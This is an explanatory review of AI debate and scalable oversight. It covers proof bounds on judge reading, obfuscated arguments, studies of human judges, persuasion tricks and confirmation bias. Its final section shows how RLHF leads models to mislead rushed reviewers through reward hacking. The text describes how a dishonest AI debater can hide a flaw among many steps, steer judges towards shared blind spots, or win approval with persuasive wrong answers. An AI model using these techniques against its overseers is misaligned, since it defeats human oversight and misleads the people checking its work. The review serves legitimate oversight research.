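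A computer can work out any such function with a circuit of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(circuit size) + 3,

where the circuit size is the number of gates. The proof uses cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂(circuit size) bits. The judge then reads three more bits, which are the gate's two inputs and the output that Alice claimed for it.

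In a circuit of 2²⁰ gates (just over a million), Bob's gate number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total, although Alice has written more than a million. Doubling the circuit adds only one bit to what the judge reads, whereas doubling the work halves the share an ordinary reviewer can read.

If the answer to a debate can depend on any of the n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. After each bit, the judge can go to one of two places next, depending on whether it was a 0 or a 1. A judge who reads ℓ bits therefore has fewer than 2^ℓ places they could ever look, and these must include all n input bits. For an input of 2²⁰ bits, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that letting the judge choose places at random lowers this minimum by no more than three bits, if the judge may be wrong up to a third of the time.

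### Applying the method to the judge's own work

An ordinary debate can leave the judge with a long transcript to read and think through. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that a judge needs to read only O(log n) bits, at most a constant multiple of log n, to settle any question that an efficient debate can decide. A debate is efficient if its length and the judge's work are both polynomial. The converse also holds, so an efficient debate can decide any question that a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits.

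The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's reasoning. After the debate, Alice writes out every step a careful judge would take from the transcript to a verdict. Bob points to a step that is wrong, and the real judge checks only that one. Suppose the input has 1,024 bits and a careful judge would need a circuit of 1,024³ gates, or about a billion, to reach a verdict. Since 1,024³ is 2³⁰, the real judge reads at most 33 bits.

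An input of a million bits needs very few queries, but the number depends on how difficult the problem is. The bound is about 43 if a careful judge's work grows with the square of the input's length, and about 63 if it grows with the cube. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem, but that figure is the minimum.

The number of bits a judge reads is also a poor guide to how long the check takes. Anyone can check that 81 + 18 is not 109, but a person may need a long time to understand what one step in a large program is for. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes what a debate about code might look like. An AI system submits a large change, and a second system objects that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system responds by tracing the function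 step by step. The second then disputes a single step, where the code calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one documented. The judge can look up the installed version without reading the rest of the change.

The bound of log₂(circuit size) + 3 assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, that they can write the whole computation as steps under rules everyone accepts in advance, and that the judge always evaluates the checked step correctly. A sum meets these conditions, but a forecast of whether a new factory will pay off has no agreed list of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between actual language models need as little reading as the theory predicts. Much of the other theoretical work on debate tries to replace one of these assumptions with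 a more realistic one.

### When the honest side costs too much

To win the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of each range has the wrong count. This is easy for primes below 64. But the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 200, that is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take about 40,000 years on a machine that does 10¹⁸ steps a second. The judge's part would still involve only 200 splits. Alice can make up false counts without computing anything, but Bob wouldn't have time to find out where they are wrong.

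*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar that uses exponentially many. The protocols are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both have a manageable amount of work. They can also handle AI systems whose behaviour is partly random, which the 2018 method for debating a long simulation could not.

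The drawback is that debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. For the sum, this takes almost no extra work, because Alice needs the running totals anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that for a large change to a program, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Alice has to produce all this even though the judge does not have to read it, so doubly-efficient debate covers fewer problems than the original proposal was meant to cover.

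### Hiding a flaw among many steps

In recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into a few subclaims, choose one to dispute, and break that one down in turn, until they reach something the judge can decide. This way, they don't have to write out the full argument. In 2020, Beth Barnes identified a weakness in this method, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't tell which is false.

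Suppose Alice gives a 200-step argument for a false conclusion. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, so he knows that at least one step is wrong. But each step would take months to check, and if only one is wrong, a guess has a 1 in 200 chance of finding it. The judge sees that Bob can't name an error, which would also be true if Alice's argument were sound. Alice doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments emerged naturally in Barnes's experiments.

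Prover-estimator debate removes the need for Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice must then argue that one of his probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If Bob gives each of the 200 steps a probability of 99.5%, and errors in different steps are independent, the probability that every step is right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. He can therefore doubt the conclusion without rejecting any particular step. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, she can't show that any of his probabilities is unreasonable. If she does know, arguing that 99.5% is too high for that step would expose the flaw in her own argument.

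Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, using not much more computation than Alice, can always find probabilities that she can't tell apart from the truth. But Bob could also use low probabilities to attack a long argument that is correct. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't have a large effect on whether the original claim is true. The 200-step argument isn't stable, because taking half a percentage point off the probability of each step makes a certain conclusion doubtful. An argument based on 200 separate tests could easily be stable if it needed only a clear majority of them to pass.

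An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given what is known about others), which caused an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using the overall probability of each subclaim.

The procedure rejects a true claim if every manageable way of breaking it down is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the procedure can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. An honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice in that case, but only on average over many questions. For code, stability means that Alice has to supply enough good tests that the conclusion doesn't depend on any one of them. Many correct programs may lack such evidence, so an overseer using this method would have to reject some good work.

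*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler procedure that works for the same problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate next.

Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if a majority of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he then has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a paper that doesn't support it. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it may be as low as 1 in 50. He can then object that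 the claim is too sensitive to mistakes, and Alice loses even if her count is right.

Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, which is about 4 when Alice claims 66 papers and 50 when she claims 50. Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim at each level of the debate. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, he reaches a false claim at the bottom at least once in 64 attempts on average, so about 190 attempts give a 95% chance of catching Alice. If every claim had 99 subclaims, the bottom level would contain 970,299 claims.

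The new procedure has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for each question, not just on average, and honest play is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob may need a different strategy for each strategy that Alice might use. Li and colleagues expect this to make AI systems easier to train in practice.

They also prove that no procedure can do substantially better on the same problem if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking a person questions and using the answers without knowing how the person reaches them. Their procedure is "instance-optimal" in this sense. Each attempt ends with a judgement about one claim, so 190 attempts could take far more human time than the single check in cross-examination. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a model could learn to predict human verdicts and judge most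 debates itself. This would save time, but the overseer would have to trust the predictions.

### When the judge is wrong

All these methods fail if the judge gets the final step wrong. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. A debater can also persuade people with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added tricks such as jargon and extra length to one side of written debates, which shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

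Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that systematic errors are especially dangerous because debaters can steer towards them. He presented this analysis in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a February 2026 talk. In a June paper, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, he, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call for solutions.

Suppose a judge is right about 99% of possible steps. The other 1% all involve confusing the share of sick people who test positive with the share of people testing positive who are sick. If debates ended on random steps, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But a dishonest Alice can build her argument so that its only false step involves this confusion. Bob points to that step, and the judge rules it correct. Alice can win every time this way, so a judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of how safe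 the debate is.

Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. If five jurors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if a question triggers a bias they share, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. Even so, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges improved most when the researchers pooled their votes.

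Another approach is to design the debate so that a few wrong judgements can't change the result. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that the judge is wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Its protocol lets Bob tamper with some of the judge's answers. Alice then needs an argument that still works despite this tampering, much as she needs a stable argument in prover-estimator debate. Researchers could test the assumption about the judge in experiments.

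Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, account for the checker's mistakes in their guarantee. They study a person questioning a single AI system, with no opposing debater. The person accepts the AI's claim after enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. Someone has to supply upper limits on how likely a false claim is to pass each check and how likely the person is to carry out the check wrongly. From these, Zhang and colleagues calculate limits on how often the person will accept a false claim or reject a true one. The limit on accepting false claims holds whatever strategy the AI uses.

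Suppose a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing a check that the person does correctly, and the person makes a mistake in at most 5% of checks. The false claim then has at most a 55% chance of passing any one check, and at most a 0.55⁵, or about 5%, chance of passing five in a row. If the AI always answers adequately, a true claim has at least a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of passing all five. Using ten checks lowers the limit for false claims to about 0.25%, but it also lowers the guarantee for true claims to about 60%.

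Adding checks also leaves less time for each one, and a rushed person may make more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues show that dividing the work can still be worthwhile if the smaller checks are much easier. In their example of multiplying two large tables of numbers, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not. However, they assumed how demanding each task would be, and their simulations used a second AI system in place of the person.

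It is hard to know what limit to assume for real people's error rates. Participants in Microsoft's third study accepted 46% of wrong answers after several minutes with each, so 5% may be optimistic, although the checks in that study were much larger than the ones Zhang and colleagues have in mind. The limit also has to hold for any questions the AI can steer the person towards, so a low average error rate is not enough. If the AI can always steer towards a blind spot, the only safe limit is 100%, and no number of checks will help. Choosing checks at random makes steering harder. But a random check of a conference schedule with 100 requirements has only a 1% chance of finding a single conflict, while an opposing debater who knew about the conflict could point directly to it.

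### Competing interests in economics

Economists had already studied how a decision-maker can learn from people who want to influence the decision. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts asked when the decision-maker will learn everything relevant from such people. They assumed that the interested parties can withhold information or be vague, but can't say anything false, because the decision-maker can verify what they say.

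Suppose a manager knows that a project will return 2 million dollars and wants the board to expect as much as possible. The board knows only that it will return 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 million, each equally likely. The manager says, truthfully, that the return will be at least 2 million. A naive board averages the remaining figures and expects 3.5 million. A sceptical board reasons that a manager with a better figure would have mentioned it, and concludes that the return is 2 million. Managers gain nothing by being vague with a sceptical board, so the board learns the truth from a single interested party.

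To reason like this, the board has to know what the manager wants and that the manager knows the exact return. If the manager might not know it, "at least 2 million" could be all the manager can report. A rival who wants the board to reject the project can help a board that doesn't know these things or isn't suspicious. If the rival also knows the return, they will say that it is at most 2 million. Even a naive board can then combine the two statements to get exactly 2 million.

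Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to inform a naive or poorly informed decision-maker. It can work, for example, when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. But if two managers both stood to benefit from the project, both would say "at least 2 million", and a naive board would still expect 3.5 million.

AI debate gives two systems opposed interests by making one's win the other's loss, but this works only if both really try to win. It also can't rely on the rule against false statements. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the threat of verification prevents lies, and the decision-maker can verify statements without using any resources. A judge with little time can verify very few statements, so the threat is credible only if the opponent can find a false statement and the judge recognises it as false.

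## Experiments with people judging debates

Most researchers who test how often people judge debates correctly compare debate with consultancy, because accuracy after a debate means little without a comparison. In consultancy, a single adviser with no opponent argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time. The judge can usually question the adviser. A judge who always believed the adviser would be right only 50% of the time, so consultancy tests how well people resist a persuasive liar. In open consultancy, the adviser picks the answer. A judge who always believed the adviser would then be right exactly as often as the adviser, which could be 95% of the time for a good AI system. This is closer to everyday use of an AI system that is usually right.

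### Ninety seconds with a long story

The first experiments gave judges very little time. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), fourteen freelance writers read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and wrote arguments about them. Each argument defended one of two possible answers to a question, in up to 500 characters and with up to three short excerpts as support. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer.

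The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story before choosing an answer. They had only the story in one version of the task, the story and the excerpts in another, and the story, the excerpts and the arguments in a third.

Showing workers excerpts from the story improved their accuracy, but adding arguments did not. Workers who had only the story answered 63 to 70% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Accuracy was 72 to 74% with excerpts and 68 to 72% with both excerpts and arguments. The main benefit apparently came from having someone point to the right part of the story.

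The short time limit probably doesn't explain why the arguments were no use. In a pilot, the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference. Most workers in the main study submitted an answer before the 90 seconds were up, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the arguments didn't help because the writers worked independently and so couldn't point out what was wrong with each other's arguments. Also, of the 91 workers who answered a survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading.

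*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added a round of counter-arguments. This time the judges were 16 people who had done well in a pilot, with up to five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judges could also decline to answer. When the researchers changed the scoring so that answering improved a judge's expected score only if the judge was at least 75% sure, judges were wrong about equally often with the arguments (13.3%) and without them (13.7%).

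### Hiding the story from the judge

Debate did better when judges could not read the story at all. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the stories, which came from the same collection. In each round, a debater wrote up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions, and after each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

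There was no clock, but continuing cost points. The judge's score was

S = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% and stops at once scores −0.32. Another round is worth its cost only if the judge expects it to help about as much as raising that 80% to 83%.

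Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues put the realistic maximum accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful official answers.

Judges made about 25 mistakes under each procedure. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, a dishonest consultant had kept the key evidence from the judge. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve as debaters become more skilled, and consultancy to get worse. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would become more skilled too, so this needs testing.

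Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found some support for this prediction with AI debaters. They also hid the text from the judges and let the debaters use verified quotations. Making the debaters more persuasive raised judges' accuracy, whereas making consultants more persuasive lowered it. Human judges benefited substantially from debate. AI judges reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for an expert judge.

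### Why the early results differed

More time probably does not explain why debate helped in 2023 but not in 2022. The 2022 judges did no better with 120 seconds than with 60, and arguments did not help those who had five minutes. However, the 2023 judges could take as long as they liked on each round, and no one has tested whether they would have done as well in five minutes.

The number of rounds is not a convincing explanation either, since debates in 2023 averaged 2.7 rounds and the second 2022 experiment had two. But the 2023 judges could ask about whatever confused them, while the 2022 judges read arguments written in advance.

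Hiding the story probably mattered more. The crowdworkers could already answer about two-thirds of the questions by searching the story, so arguments could help them less, and reading the arguments took time away from searching. Judges who can't see the story start at 50% accuracy and learn about it only from the debaters.

Hiding the text from judges is not enough on its own to give debate an advantage, though. Michael and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was less convincing than people when it argued for the wrong answer as a consultant, and judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 60% when the consultant was a person. An opponent adds little if the judge can already tell that the consultant's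 answer is wrong. AI systems have become much more capable since 2023, so the student debaters may now be a better guide than GPT-4 to what an overseer will face.

The experiments also tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have well-chosen excerpts, while Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposing debaters than with a single adviser, called a consultant, when both formats include quotations. Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw only the debaters' quotations, so some of the 84% may be due to the quotations and not the arguments. The amount of quotation can't fully explain the result, because consultants quoted more per round than debaters did and judges still did worse with consultants.

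### When the adviser is usually right

In these consultancies the adviser was wrong half the time and judges knew to be suspicious, whereas people who oversee a good AI system expect it to be right. Researchers have studied the latter situation with an approach called sandwiching. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from an AI system that knows more than they do, and researchers check the results against the answers of experts, who know more than the system.

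In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and reached a less hopeful conclusion. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right if they had exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but the pattern also fits participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting whatever the model said.

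That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching a mistake through questioning. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 40%. A model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 20% + (80% × 75%) = 80%. If a better model knows everything the person knows, the strategy gives the same result as accepting all the model's answers, and the person is no better at spotting the mistakes that remain.

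Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which few participants would know the answers. They asked 192 people two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each participant answered four questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5, and spent about seven minutes on each. Participants knew that the model was usually right. Its original answers were right on exactly three of the four questions.

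People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have got 75% by accepting its original answers. The model gave 192 wrong answers, and participants ended up with the correct answer in 72 of those cases, so their false acceptance rate was about 63%. They also got wrong about 18% of the questions that the model had originally answered correctly. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model itself switched to arguing for the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, participants drew contradictions out of the model or worked out the answer by questioning it in several ways.

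### Confirmation bias and the case for simply agreeing

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and believe information that supports what one already thinks. Unlike automation bias, it isn't limited to trust in machines. Someone who expects an AI system to be right may search for facts that support its answer, find some, and feel they have checked the answer.

Recchia and colleagues saw signs of this in a second study. Participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. Half of them also received advice from GPT-4 on how to investigate its answers, but the advice gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

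Considering the opposite view is a well-known remedy for confirmation bias. In the first study, half of the participants read an argument for each answer before talking to the model. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other half did. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other half, but the planned statistical tests found no reliable benefit. They also did better on questions the model had got wrong, but that result came from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

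Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to beat deference, which means accepting whatever the AI system answers. Deference takes no time, and its accuracy rises as systems improve. An experiment in which the adviser is wrong half of the time can't show whether a method passes this test, because deference is then right only half of the time.

Overall accuracy can also make deference look too good, because someone who always defers accepts every wrong answer. Participants in the first study corrected 72 wrong answers and rejected about 103 right ones. Their effort was worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is true of many tasks. But the ratio gets worse as the AI system improves. If the system were right 95% of the time and people made both kinds of mistake at the same rates as in the study, they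 would reject about nine right answers for every wrong one they corrected.

### Debates that change people's minds

Two larger experiments from 2026 used more capable AI debaters. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, each giving three speeches of up to 100 words. The judges answered before and after the debate.

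In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for research into such flights and decided that they were not viable. The honest debater described Concorde, which entered service in 1976. Its opponent replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," and denied that there were any reliable supersonic airliners.

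The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief, such as that no one had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Among the 92 people who each judged one debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Nineteen changed from the wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among those with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still had the wrong answer after the debate.

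Consultancy did not make people more accurate. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100, more than it did after debates. A reviewer who has had a long conversation with one AI system may therefore feel much better informed without being any more accurate.

These results support debate less strongly than they may seem to. The 92 judges began well below 50% correct, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 53 of 92 right about 9% of the time. With groups this small, the gap between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could also be due to chance. The comparison within each group is stronger evidence, because people corrected their own answers after a debate but not after a consultancy. Outside experts did not check the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote for the debates.

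### Several judges voting

Carro and colleagues also tested whether combining judges' votes improves accuracy. They put people who had read the same debate separately into 72 groups of three after the fact and counted their votes. The majority was right in 62.5% of groups. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy reached 65.3%, the highest in the study, up from 45.8% before the debate. The difference between weighted and simple voting is only two groups out of 72.

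Most of the improvement came from the debate. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 65% of the time, so an overseer would need three people's time to gain about five percentage points.

Voting also does little to help a group that shares a false belief. With weighted votes, groups were right after the debate 86% of the time when most members started with a true general belief, and 44% of the time when most started with a false one. An overseer who picks three reviewers with the same background and assumptions could get a group that mostly starts with a false belief, and have no way of knowing.

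In another part of the study, small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, although their confidence went up. Voting separately would have taken less time and been about as accurate.

### Debates with added tricks

In the second 2026 experiment, by Liu and colleagues, each of the 369 participants read one debate about a detective story without seeing the story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used extra length, professional-sounding jargon, faulty logic or anchoring, which here meant repeatedly framing the case around the facts presented at the start.

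People's choices shifted by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used tricks (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers estimate that people chose the side that spoke first 61% of the time when neither side used tricks, 69% when that side did and 52% when its opponent did. The estimated shifts for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but there were too few participants to show that any one of them worked.

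Liu and colleagues had first tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the tricks and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate for tricks that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary jargon would probably have a smaller effect. But an AI system trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked, and it could practise far more than these researchers did.

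Participants were not good at noticing the tricks. About 55% of those who read a manipulated debate reported seeing biased arguments, but so did 49% of those who read a debate without tricks. Only 30% correctly identified the side using a trick. They sided with it less often than other participants (48% compared with 63%) but were no better at identifying it.

Even without the tricks, only about 51% of judges chose the right suspect. The questions were hard because the researchers had used the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story most often blamed. In one story, the thief's high heels had left marks in a carpet. Among participants who explained their verdict on this story, 29 of the 34 who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. Many of the others picked a colonel because his pockets were large enough to hide the stolen necklace. Pointing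 a judge to a decisive detail does not help if the judge finds something else more convincing.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The honest side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, so the gap may be due to the second pair of stories being harder rather than to an advantage in speaking first.

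### Whether the 2026 results conflict

The main findings are compatible, because a debate can give people useful information and still leave them open to manipulation. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate and found that debate helped. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tricks, but had no group that judged the case without a debate, so they could not measure whether debate helps overall.

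If both sides use the tricks equally well, their effects may roughly cancel out. If only the dishonest side uses them, and the shift is as large in Carro's debates as in Liu's, accuracy in Carro's debates would fall from 57.6% to about 49%. Judges started at 41.3%, so about half of their improvement would be lost.

Carro's and Liu's studies disagree about whether confidence reflects accuracy. Among a larger set of judges in Carro's study, 61% were right overall, and 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right. In Liu's study, confidence had no clear relation to accuracy, and the most confident judges were right less than half of the time. Michael's judges were in between, and were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure after a debate. Double-checking only the verdicts that judges are unsure about would save an overseer time, but it works only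 if confidence reflects accuracy, which seems to vary with the material.

Accuracy after debate also varies widely, from about 51% in Liu's unmanipulated debates to 84% in Michael's. The lower figures come from crowdworkers who read a fixed exchange once and could not question the debaters. Michael's judges could question the debaters, rely on verified quotations and ask for another round, and they learned from feedback after each debate. These differences may matter more than whether the debaters are people or AI systems, but no experiment has separated their effects.

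### Limits on time and limits on knowledge

Most of these experiments gave judges too little knowledge, not too little time:

| Experiment | What judges could not use | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Nothing withheld; the whole story was available | 90 seconds |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | Nothing withheld; the whole story was available | 5 minutes per judgment |
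| Michael and colleagues | The story | None, but each extra round cost points |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Outside sources | None reported |
| Carro and colleagues | Outside sources | None reported; speeches of at most 100 words |
| Liu and colleagues | The story | None; a minimum reading time |

Only the two experiments by Parrish and colleagues put judges under a strict time limit, and arguments did not help in either. Two of the others pushed people to slow down. Liu and colleagues made participants wait before moving to the next speech and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. Carro and colleagues dropped people who finished too quickly. Real overseers in a hurry would include many people like those excluded.

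A debate can still save time compared with reading everything. Sessions in Michael's experiment averaged about 1,000 words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, while a 5,000-word story takes 20. Judges avoided about four-fifths of the reading, and their accuracy was about 8 points below the realistic maximum of 92.5%. This leaves out the time they spent thinking and writing questions, which might be considerable.

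Rushing the judges could easily reduce that accuracy. In 38% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of the mistaken verdicts, including some of the same ones, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters had no chance to respond. These judges had no deadline, and the penalty for continuing was small. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round when a judge tries to end a debate at either of those points. This would prevent some mistakes but take more of the judge's time.

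## Training an AI system against a rushed or weaker judge

A judge's mistake can have wider effects in training than in an experiment, where it affects one verdict. Training on the judge's verdicts makes an AI system more likely to repeat whatever won approval, so a single mistake can affect everything the system does afterwards.

### How a verdict becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts many tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt. Training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For many tasks, the score has to come from someone's judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people first rate or compare a sample of answers. Asking people to score every attempt would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

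*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities in this process. The first is true correctness. In the study's programming problems, a program is correct if it passes every test in a set that people wrote without a time limit, with an average of 34 tests per set. The second is the human rating, which is whether a person with limited time thinks the program is correct. The third is an automated stand-in for that rating, and training uses only this one.

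In a pilot, people checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues used the two simplest tests for each problem as the stand-in. Its verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts (0.63). True correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49. The stand-in predicted people's approval better than true correctness did because it missed some of the same errors they did.

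Reward hacking means raising the score a judge gives without doing the task better. A simple made-up example shows how it can develop. Suppose 50% of a system's answers are correct, 30% are obviously wrong and 20% are wrong but persuasive. The judge approves 90% of the correct answers, 20% of the obviously wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive ones, and the automated stand-in copies the judge exactly. Each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

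| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Answers the judge approves | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 2 | 68% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 59% | 92% | 95% |
| 50 | 14% | 94% | 95% |

Correctness rises at first, because training removes the obviously wrong answers. After that, training slowly replaces correct answers with persuasive ones, because their approval rate is five points higher. A developer who saw only the approval rate would think the system was still improving.

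If the judge approved 85% of the persuasive answers instead of 95%, the correct answers would eventually dominate. Yet this judge would assess 72% of the original answers correctly, compared with 70% for the first judge. A small difference in accuracy before training can lead to opposite results, depending on which errors the judge makes.

### People with three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The passages came from the same collection as those in the debate experiments at New York University. For each task, people then judged answers to 250 questions from the model before and after this training, without knowing which version had written them.

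The researchers hired the 35 readers through a freelancing site and gave them three minutes with the passage to decide whether an answer and its supporting argument were right. The ten programmers were university students with Python experience. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two automated rewards. One imitated people who had judged arguments about the same kind of question. The other imitated visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two AI models' answers.

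| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| People's error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

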